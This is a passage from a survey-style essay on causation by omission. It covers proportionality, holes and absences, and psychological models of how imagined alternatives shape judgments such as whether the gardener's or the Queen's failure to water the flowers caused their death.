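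The Prince's case goes wrong only because his next choice happened to be a cold walk. Tiehen's *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences* describes a similar case in which someone eats stale biscuits and gets a stomach ache. He would not have had the ache if he had been riding a spaceship to the moon. But if he had neither ridden a spaceship nor eaten the biscuits, he would have watched the news and felt fine. The biscuits were therefore needed for the ache, and his failure to go to the moon was not a cause.

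Weslake therefore stops asking which alternative *would* have happened and considers all the alternatives that deserve attention. The relevant alternatives to a specific event are the other ways in which the general event could have come about, limited to serious possibilities. He redefines the two terms:

- A general event is sufficient for an effect if the effect would still have occurred under every relevant alternative to each more specific event.
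- A specific event is needed for an effect if, for every more general event, the effect would not have occurred under at least one relevant alternative.

Going to the theatre is a relevant alternative to eating the biscuit. If the Prince had gone, he would still have failed to water the plant, but he would have had no stomach ache. The biscuit was therefore needed for the ache, and the principle no longer counts his neglect of the plant as a cause of the ache. In Example 1, the plant dies whether he eats, walks or goes to the theatre, so the biscuit still does not count as a cause of its death. This assumes that possibilities in which he gets somebody else to water the plant are irrelevant, an assumption Weslake considers natural.

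### Cheap sufficiency

Both versions of the principle have a further problem, which Weslake calls cheap sufficiency. In Example 2, consider the "either-or" event of the Prince's eating a biscuit or going for a cold walk. It is less specific than his eating the biscuit, and it is sufficient for the stomach ache. The principle therefore does not count the biscuit as a cause of the ache. (Weslake treats the ache as depending on the biscuit here, although in his example the walk would have caused an ache anyway.)

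The trick works for any effect, because we can always define an event that occurs whenever at least one thing sufficient for the effect occurs. For the plant's death, the event is the plant getting no water, or being poisoned, or burning, and so on through every way a plant can die. Nothing sufficient for the death is less specific than this event, so only this event passes the test. This does not make Weslake's principle false, because the principle gives only a sufficient condition for causation. But we then can't use it to decide whether gardeners, biscuits or any other ordinary things are causes.

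Some philosophers deny that such mixed events exist. Yablo weighs proportionality against naturalness, which is roughly how well a description follows real divisions in the world. Others require all the alternatives to work through the same type of causal process. Weslake points out that a solution to the Prince's problem must also work for omissions, and it is hard to say how one omission could be more natural than another or belong to a causal process. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* raises a doubt about appealing to naturalness even for positive events, since drinking poison does not seem any less natural than drinking hemlock.

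### Proportionality as a guide to explanation

Weslake concludes that proportionality may belong in the theory of explanation instead of the theory of causation. On his view, the biscuit did cause the plant's death, and the Prince's neglect of the plant did cause his stomach ache. People resist saying so because it would misleadingly suggest that no better explanation was available. A contrastive theory of causation could also accept versions of both claims, but he thinks it cannot explain why people resist them.

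His account relies on a rule from Eric Swanson (2010). Many events can lie on a single causal path to an outcome, and a speaker who holds the path responsible should "use good representatives of that path for the purposes at hand". Eating the biscuit and failing to water the plant represent the same path to the plant's death, so there is no reason to mention both if one is a better representative. Swanson defends the rule by arguing that it fits general principles of economy in conversation and thought and explains a range of judgments about causes.

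Weslake adds that a good representative should help to explain the outcome, and he names two qualities that make an explanation better:

- Abstraction: one explanation is better than another if it applies in every situation where the other does, and in more besides. The Prince's failure to water the plant covers naps and walks as well as biscuits, so it explains the plant's death better than the biscuit does.
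- Insensitivity: an explanation is better if the dependence would survive more changes in the circumstances. The stomach ache depended on the neglect of the plant only because of how the Prince neglected it. The biscuit is therefore the better explanation of the ache.

These qualities can conflict. The failure to water the plant is also more abstract than the biscuit as an explanation of the stomach ache, so Weslake has to say that its sensitivity matters more in that case. He treats how people weigh the two as an empirical question. Experiments suggest that proportionality affects causal judgments, but they do not show whether people apply it to causes or to explanations. Weslake also admits that cheap sufficiency returns, because the long list of ways for a plant to die is more abstract than any sensible explanation of its death.

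His account does not refute claim (2), and he regards the appeal to what is worth saying as the standard response to the Queen. His two qualities add little to that response. Neither the gardener's omission nor the Queen's is more abstract, since either can occur without the other. Insensitivity alone does not distinguish them either, because the flowers' death stops depending on either person once the other comes. The Queen's omission is more sensitive only if we regard the gardener's coming as a more relevant change than hers, and Weslake accepts that we need some standard of relevance to decide which changes count.

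*Causation, absences, and the Prince of Wales* (Maslen 2020) defends the counterfactual approach without appealing to proportionality. Maslen holds that where the Prince's eating and his failure to water the plant depend on each other, they have a common cause, such as an earlier decision. Lewis's ban on backtracking rules out reasoning from the Prince not eating the biscuit to a different earlier decision, and from there to his watering the plant, because this changes the past.

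This reply works if the Prince chose between watering the plant and eating a biscuit. It works less well if he would have watered the plant had a servant removed the biscuit tin at the last moment. In that case the biscuit distracted him from the plant, and eating it may have been a cause of the plant's death.

A referee gave Maslen a case where a common cause is harder to find. Eating biscuits on Earth prevents the Prince from walking on the moon at the same time, so his stomach ache depends on his not walking on the moon. Maslen suggests that his not being on the moon shortly before is a common cause of both. Maslen also considers ignoring all dependence between simultaneous events that rule each other out, but concedes that this could exclude genuine simultaneous causation, such as an instantaneous signal, and does not solve this problem. Maslen agrees with those who appeal to pragmatics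 in the Queen's case.

### Missing tissue and missing Gore-Tex

Whereas proportionality limits causes by their level of detail, Phillip John Meadows, in *Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy*, limits causal absences by what they depend on. He begins with people born with Fallot's tetralogy, a heart condition that includes a hole in the wall between the left and right sides. Blood that has not picked up oxygen passes through the hole, so the body gets too little oxygen. Cardiologists say the missing heart tissue is a cause of this shortage.

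Surgeons often close the hole with a patch of Gore-Tex, a synthetic material. If Gore-Tex had been in the hole, the patient would have had enough oxygen, so the shortage depends on the absence of Gore-Tex as well as on the absence of tissue. It also depends on the absence of every other material that would have blocked the hole, so the Queen of England problem arises for materials as well as for people.

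Meadows finds the difference in the nature of holes. A hole depends on its host, the object it is in, and ceases to exist if the host does. Filling a hole does not always destroy it, since a finger can fill the hole in a ring without removing it. Only filling it with the material of the host does that. Meadows concludes that the hole in the heart is the absence of heart tissue and not the absence of Gore-Tex. He proposes that an absence in an object causes an event if and only if:

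- the absence meets the conditions that a general theory of causation sets for any cause;
- the absence could not exist without that particular object;
- the missing material is the kind that the object is made of.

The absence of heart tissue meets all three conditions, but the absence of Gore-Tex fails the last. The test does not refer to norms or probabilities, and it can be added to a dependence theory or another theory of causation.

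Meadows tests this limit on Gore-Tex heart patches that fail. He holds that if a patch comes loose, the missing tissue again causes the oxygen shortage, because the patch had only prevented the hole from having its usual effect. If the patch tears, there is a new hole in the Gore-Tex, so the absence of Gore-Tex is now a cause too. If the hospital runs out of patches, the relevant absence is in its supplies, not in the patient's heart. This also explains why nobody would blame a lack of Gore-Tex for a Neolithic patient's death, since there was no supply chain from which it could be missing.

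Meadows's test gives a less welcome result when an open bottle falls over and spills. People tend to blame the missing cork, not the missing glass, but the test favours the glass because the hole in the neck is an absence of the material the bottle is made of. He accepts this as a small revision of common sense. But people think of the cork because corks usually keep bottles from spilling, just as gardeners usually keep flowers from dying, so in this respect the flowers are more like the bottle than the heart.

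For absences that are not holes, Meadows offers a second test. Suppose a Gore-Tex patch inflames the heart wall, a surgeon removes it, and the inflammation goes down. The absence of Gore-Tex seems to have caused this. He holds that an absence at a surface causes an event there if it meets the general conditions for causes, depends on that particular surface, and is of something that used to be there. Tissue from the membrane around a cow's heart, which surgeons once used for patches, might also have inflamed the wall. But this patient never had any, so its absence did not cause the inflammation to go down.

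### Absences as roles

Meadows compares his view with that of Tiehen, who also holds that absences depend on something more basic. Tiehen borrows from functionalism in the philosophy of mind, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects. On that definition, creatures with quite different bodies could all be in pain. To define an absence in the same way, such as a failure to water a plant, we collect the accepted causal claims about it, including that it leads to the plant's death. The failure is then defined as having some property that plays this causal role. Napping and watching the news can both play it.

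Tiehen holds that the gardener's nap is not identical to his failure to water the plant but realises it, meaning that the nap plays the role that defines the failure. This improves on the suggestion that the failure was the nap, which may not cover a gardener with several distractions. On Yablo's test, the failure is then the cause rather than the nap, since the plant would still have died if the gardener had stayed awake and failed to water it.

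One objection to Tiehen's theory is that it makes failing to water a plant an "either-or" property, that of napping or watching the news or writing a novel and so on, and Lewis refused to accept events of that kind. Tiehen must also assume that a property could not have had different causal powers. Otherwise there could be worlds where watering a plant kills it in just the way neglect does here, and a gardener who watered his plants there would, by the theory's definition, be failing to water them.

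The patched heart keeps blood from crossing between its two sides, as a healthy heart does. Meadows therefore objects that, on a theory based on causal roles, either both hearts contain an absence or neither does. Yet the patched heart still has a hole behind the patch. Tiehen might answer that the two hearts differ in their causal powers, because only the patched one will leak if the Gore-Tex comes loose.

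Neither theory settles which people's omissions are causes. One of Tiehen's options for Santa Claus, who also failed to water the plant, is to deny that absences involving non-existent people are causes. That would exclude Santa but not the Queen, who existed. In a footnote, Tiehen concedes that his theory does not solve her case. On his theory, the biscuit replaces the Prince's neglect of the plant as the cause of the Prince's ache, but the Queen's hosting a gala cannot replace her omission in the same way, because nobody thinks that the gala killed the flowers either. He mentions Dowe's response, which also excludes the gardener as a cause, and Lewis's, which counts the Queen as one.

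### From hearts to gardeners

Meadows also doubts that his tests extend to omissions. The tests choose between kinds, and in the heart example the competing absences are absences of different kinds of material. In the garden example, every omission is of the same kind, a failure to water the flowers, and only the person who failed to do it differs.

His second test can explain the missing water. There was water around the roots earlier in the summer, its absence depends on the surface of those roots, and that absence causes them to dry out. This improves on Beebee's account because it makes a lack of water a real cause. But Dowe arrived at the same cause, and it leaves open who caused the lack of water. The test also seems too strict in requiring that the missing thing used to be present, since seeds sown in sand that has never been wet still fail to sprout for lack of water.

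Meadows suggests that the idea might extend to systems. A magnetic track and the train hovering above it form a system, and if the track is destroyed, the absence of magnetic material causes the train to fall. If a gardener and his flowers also form a system, his omission could be a cause while the omissions of people outside the system are not. Meadows takes no position on this because it is unclear what social systems are and who belongs to them.

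Whether this limit avoids norms depends on what makes someone part of the system. If regular care does, a gardener who has watered the flowers every week belongs to the system and the Queen does not. But a gardener who promised to come for the first time this week has not yet done anything for the flowers. He belongs to the system only if his promise makes him part of it, and then the limit depends on a norm.

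## How imagined alternatives could produce the judgment

Psychologists have asked why people call the gardener's omission a cause but deny that the Queen's is one. On the leading account, people imagine how things might have gone differently, and they imagine some alternatives much more readily than others. They call something a cause if changing it changes the outcome in the alternatives they imagine.

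### The professor's pen

Much of this work started from Knobe and Fraser's pen experiment (2008), in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from the receptionist's desk, though only assistants are allowed to. On average, participants rated the professor 5.2 out of 7 as a cause of the receptionist's problem and the assistant 2.8. In the story, professors and assistants both usually take pens and differ only in whether the rule allows it, so the professor's higher rating can't be explained by his doing something unusual.

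In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) explain this by how people think about alternatives. When something abnormal happens, people tend to ask what would have happened if something more normal had happened instead. They seldom imagine a normal event replaced by an abnormal one. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones who dies in a traffic accident on his way home. Some read that he had left work early that day, and others that he had taken an unusual route. Asked to complete his family's thought "if only...", people mostly changed whichever was unusual, the time or the route. Similarly, someone thinking about the dead flowers readily imagines the gardener watering them, but may never ask what would have happened if the Queen had come.

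Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit serves a purpose. Someone who knows all the equations in a causal model can already predict what any intervention would do, so it is not obvious why anyone also needs to say which things were the causes. Their answer is that such judgments pick out, from everything that *could* be changed to get a different outcome, what *should* be changed. A student who fails a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, but she will learn more from the thought that she could have drunk less the night before. They give a reason for each kind of norm:

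- Statistical norms: changing the unusual factor is more likely to work again. Suppose a reviewer rejects a paper for using the word "and" more than three times a page. Avoiding such reviewers will help the author in future, but avoiding "and" will not.
- Moral norms: it is better to stop the professor breaking a fair rule than to make the assistant go without a pen to compensate.
- Norms of proper functioning: if it is Lauren's job to oil a machine and Jane does it instead, something else may go wrong, because the factory relies on Jane doing her own work.

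In an experiment with the last story, participants rated Lauren 3.34 and Jane 0.37 as the cause of the machine's breakdown, on a scale from 0 to 6. All three reasons also apply to the flowers. Getting the gardener to keep his promises would save them next summer too. Sending the Queen would be a poor policy for looking after flower beds and would disrupt the rest of her work.

But the best thing to change is not always what people call the cause. If the gardener is a habitual liar, the owner would do better to install a sprinkler than to reform him, but his omission still seems to be a cause of the flowers' death. Hitchcock and Knobe claim only that the ordinary criteria generally direct people to good interventions, and they do not define causation by this purpose.

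They also tested whether people simply name whoever they blame as the cause. In one story, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, a pharmacist approves it as the rules allow, and the patient recovers. Nobody is to blame for a recovery, but participants still rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause than the pharmacist's, with averages of 3.9 and 2.5 out of 7. Among the 327 philosophers in the sample of 3,422, the averages were 5.3 and 3.5. The gap supports the view that norms affect causal judgments even without blame, although the overall average for the doctor was slightly on the "disagree" side of the scale.

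Blanchard mentions a rival account, on which these judgments serve to find dependence that would carry over to other circumstances. He thinks this account does not predict that norms strongly influence the judgments. It would still rank the Queen low if the gardener is reliable, because in most weeks it makes no difference whether she comes. To tell the two accounts apart, we need cases in which what people usually do conflicts with what they are supposed to do.

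### A formula for causal strength

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, make the idea precise. Suppose people judge whether C caused E by imagining the situation many times. C is present in some of the imagined cases and absent in others, and the more normal C is, the more often they imagine it present. When they imagine C absent, they check whether E would have failed to happen in the actual circumstances, which measures whether C was necessary. When they imagine C present, they check whether E would have happened even if the background had been somewhat different, which measures whether C was sufficient. The strength of C as a cause is the average result:

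strength = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

P is how often people imagine something, which may differ from its real probability. Icard and colleagues assume that P rises with normality, a blend of what usually happens and what ought to happen.

The receptionist has a problem only if both people take pens. Suppose people imagine the professor taking a pen 50% of the time and the assistant taking one 90% of the time. Each act was necessary, so its necessity is 1, and its sufficiency is the chance that the other person takes a pen. The professor's strength is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and the assistant's is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

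The formula also makes a prediction that earlier work had not considered. If either of two events would have been enough, neither was necessary, and each was fully sufficient. The strength of each is then just P(C present), so an abnormal event should seem *less* of a cause than a normal one. Icard and colleagues tested this with stories such as one in which Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector. In some versions, Billy was not supposed to be there. These are the average ratings of Billy as the cause, out of 7, from 426 people:

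| | Billy broke a rule | Billy followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome needed both people | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| One person was enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |

A second experiment, with 370 people and events that were unlikely instead of forbidden, showed the same reversal.

This bears on the suspicion that people called Kate's neglect of the oil a cause only because they wanted to blame her. Blame should raise a rule-breaker's causal rating whether or not one person was enough to produce the outcome, but when one was enough, breaking the rule lowered the rating. The result does not settle the case of the flowers, which die only if everyone stays away. That case belongs in the first row of the table, where blame and the formula predict the same thing. Icard and colleagues allow that both may play a part.

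### The gardener who seldom comes

Icard and colleagues say that omissions will need a fuller theory, and they do not discuss gardeners. But their formula is easy to apply to the flowers, because two omissions that were both needed have the same structure as two missing pens. Let g be how often people imagine the gardener watering and q how often they imagine the Queen doing so. The "presence" of the cause is now the omission:

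gardener's omission = g × 1 + (1 − g) × (1 − q)
Queen's omission = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (1 − g)

Suppose g is 0.9 and q is 0.0001. The gardener's omission then scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9999, or about 0.99. The Queen's scores 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.1, or about 0.10. These scores match most people's judgments.

Suppose the gardener is unreliable and people imagine him watering only one time in ten. His omission still scores about 1.00, but the Queen's rises to 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.9, or about 0.90. People imagine her watering no more often than before, but when they imagine her staying away, they now usually imagine the gardener staying away too, so the flowers die and her score rises. The gap between the two scores is always g − q, so the gardener's omission scores higher than the Queen's only to the extent that people imagine him watering more often than her.

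If other people are included, the Queen's score is very nearly the chance that nobody else waters the flowers. That chance is also her degree of blame on Chockler and Halpern's measure, if she knows the chances.

A moral norm could restore the gap, because a promise can make people imagine the gardener watering more often than he actually does. If the promise raises g from 0.1 to 0.6, the Queen's score falls to about 0.40. There is some evidence that rules can outweigh frequencies in this way. According to Icard and colleagues, Roxborough and Cumby (2009) changed the pen story so that the assistants never took pens, though they were allowed to, and the professors always did, though they were not allowed to. Participants still tended to say that the professor, not the assistant, caused the problem.

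But Icard and colleagues do not say how people combine rules with frequencies, so we cannot use the formula to work out how much a promise adds. If a theorist chooses g to keep the Queen's score low, the theorist has assumed the judgment the formula was supposed to explain. Phillips and colleagues (2015) found that people rated an alternative as more relevant the more it conformed to norms. Researchers could similarly measure g independently by asking one group how readily they consider the gardener's coming and the Queen's, then use the answers to predict a second group's judgments about causes.

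The formula does better than Halpern and Hitchcock's theory when the gardener keeps his promise and the flowers live. His watering was necessary, since nobody else came, and sufficient, so it scores 1 however normal it was. But the formula is not enough on its own, even in this case. One simple way to measure sufficiency, which Icard and colleagues mention, is to fix the candidate and let everything else vary. If we fix the Queen's staying away and let the gardener water nine times in ten, the flowers live nine times in ten, so her staying away scores about 0.90 as a cause of their survival. We need some way to remove such candidates before ranking the rest.

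### Correlation across imagined weeks

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, separate these two tasks. The first is to distinguish factors that had some influence on an outcome, such as the lightning and the oxygen in a forest fire, from those that had none, such as the colour of the trees. The second, which their theory covers, is to judge how much each influential factor matters. The Queen's omission presumably counts as an influence, since the death depended on it. On this view, a low score would mean that her omission is a cause nobody would single out, which is close to what Lewis thought.

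They also differ from Icard and colleagues about which alternatives people imagine and how people use them. In their theory, people favour alternatives that are likely and close to what actually happened. For each basic variable, people keep its actual value with probability s, and otherwise draw a value according to its ordinary probability. The value of s that best fits their experiments is 0.73. In simple examples like the flowers, the strength of a cause is the correlation between the cause and the outcome across all the imagined cases.

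If the gardener waters in 90% of weeks, people should imagine him watering in 0.27 × 0.9, or about 24%, of cases. For the Queen, with a real chance of 0.0001, the figure is 0.0027%. The correlations can be worked out from these numbers, which gives the following comparison:

| How often the gardener really waters | Omission | Icard and colleagues | Quillien and Lucas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of weeks | Gardener's | 1.00 | 1.00 |
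| | Queen's | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10% of weeks | Gardener's | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Queen's | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Quillien and Lucas's model rates the gardener's omission as more of a cause than the Queen's even when the gardener is unreliable. The Queen almost never comes in the imagined weeks, so her conduct cannot explain why the flowers live in some weeks and die in others, while the gardener's conduct explains nearly all of that variation. But the ranking reverses when the gardener is almost certain to break his promise. If he is ten times less likely to come than the Queen, his omission scores about 0.30 and hers about 0.95. Here too, the promise has to affect what people imagine for the model to match their judgment.

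Quillien and Lucas tested the two models with games of chance. In one, a player draws a ball from each of three urns and wins by drawing at least two coloured balls. The urns hold 20 balls each, with 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls respectively. When a player drew three coloured balls, participants rated the draw from the urn with 10 as most responsible for the win. When a player won despite drawing a black ball from the urn with 19, participants rated the draw from the urn with 1 highest. Quillien and Lucas's model predicted both results, and its scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.99, against 0.67 for Icard and colleagues' formula. In another game, where the player needed a ball of each of two colours, the formula did better, at 0.98 against 0.80. Each correlation rests on only five averages. The games also involve no omissions or broken rules, so they do not show which model is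 right about the Queen.

Rehder, Zheng and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*. They taught 47 students how four hormones affect one another in mice, then asked what would have happened in particular mice and which hormones were responsible for the results. A model that combines Quillien and Lucas's two steps had a correlation of about 0.95 with the students' average judgments about responsibility, but an average correlation of only 0.73 with individual students' judgments. It also got some items wrong. A model that ignored what had actually happened fitted best for about a fifth of the students. These models therefore describe a typical response better than an individual one.

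### Whether people need to imagine anything

Some psychologists doubt that people use counterfactuals to judge causes. On the force dynamics theory, for instance, people judge causes by the forces that objects exert on one another. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, defends the counterfactual account with experiments on animated balls. One group watched 18 clips and judged whether ball A caused ball B to go through a gate, while another group judged whether B would have missed the gate without A. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.96. In other clips, the balls collided in exactly the same way, but differences in the surroundings changed what would have happened without A. People's causal judgments changed too, which a theory that considers only the actual forces cannot explain.

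Gerstenberg and his colleagues also tracked where people looked. About a quarter of people's rapid eye movements landed near the path B would have taken without A when they were asked a causal question, compared with 8% when they were asked only where B ended up. This is the most direct evidence that people imagine alternatives. Icard and colleagues did not test whether people sample alternatives, and Quillien and Lucas do not insist that people do.

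In Gerstenberg's model, people run these simulations with a rough mental version of physics. The model handles omissions by adding the missing event. To judge whether B went through the gate because A did not hit it, people imagine A hitting it. Likewise, the flowers live whether people imagine the Queen or the gardener watering them. The model therefore does not distinguish the Queen from the gardener unless something else determines which simulation people run. Gerstenberg lists what brings a particular alternative to mind as an open question.

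He does suggest another kind of simulation for judgments about people, in which we replace the person instead of changing the action. Courts do something similar when they ask what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position. A reasonable person who had made the gardener's promise would have watered the flowers, and a reasonable person in the Queen's position would have stayed at Balmoral. This test distinguishes the gardener from the Queen, but only because a reasonable person keeps promises, so the simulation now includes the norm.

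Double prevention is a harder case for counterfactual models. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* gives the example of Mike, who knocks over a bottle, and Peter, who stops Jack from catching it. The spill depends on both, but most people would say that Mike caused it more than Peter did. If people judged causes only by asking whether the outcome would have been different, they should rate Mike and Peter equally.

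Gerstenberg found the same pattern with balls. Ball B knocks away a ball that would have blocked ball E, and people give B little responsibility for E's going through the gate, although they agree that E would otherwise have missed. He concludes that people care about *how* a cause makes a difference as well as whether it does. In his model, something is a "how-cause" if altering it slightly would have changed the details of the outcome. Ball B never touches E, so it is not a how-cause, which explains its low rating. But this does not distinguish the gardener from the Queen, because neither of them touched the flowers.

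Another explanation comes from models in which people imagine normal alternatives more often than abnormal ones. A spill requires both Mike's act and Peter's, so by Icard and colleagues' formula Mike is the stronger cause if knocking over a bottle is less normal than getting in someone's way. If Peter's act is the less normal one, he should be the stronger cause. The title of the paper about Mike and Peter reports that norms moderate people's judgments in such cases, as these models predict. This finding also weakens the argument that double prevention refutes the counterfactual approach. But this defence requires people to weight the alternatives, so it does not rescue the simple claim that they call something a cause whenever the outcome depended on it.

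### From how we judge to what is true

If one of these models correctly describes how people think about the flowers, Lewis could still accept it. In Icard and colleagues' formula, the necessity of the Queen's omission is 1, the same as the gardener's, and only the weights lower her score. Lewis could say that the 1 reflects causation and the weights reflect what people find worth considering. Hitchcock and Knobe, who make norms part of the ordinary concept of causation, and Blanchard and Schaffer, who call the influence of norms a bias, could accept the same numbers. Improving the model's fit would therefore not favour any one of these views.

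Supporters of a norm-based theory could still argue that a theory of causation should fit people's judgments unless there is a good reason to reject them, and that there is no such reason when the judgments come from a process that helps people choose sensible interventions. *Norms in Actual Causation* examines two main arguments from norm-sensitive judgments to a norm-based theory of causation, and argues that in each case a theory without norms is better supported.

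Still, we could use the models to find out how much weight the denials deserve. If people deny that the Queen is a cause because they seldom imagine her coming, then getting them to imagine it repeatedly should change their answers. With the reliable gardener, raising q from 0.0001 to 0.5 raises her score in Icard and colleagues' formula from 0.10 to 0.55. McGrath predicts no such change, since she thinks Alice would still deny that Carlos killed her plant even after agreeing that he could have saved it. An experiment could decide between these predictions. If people did change their minds, we would still have to ask whether they had corrected a mistake or merely overlooked the difference between someone who promised to come and someone who did not.
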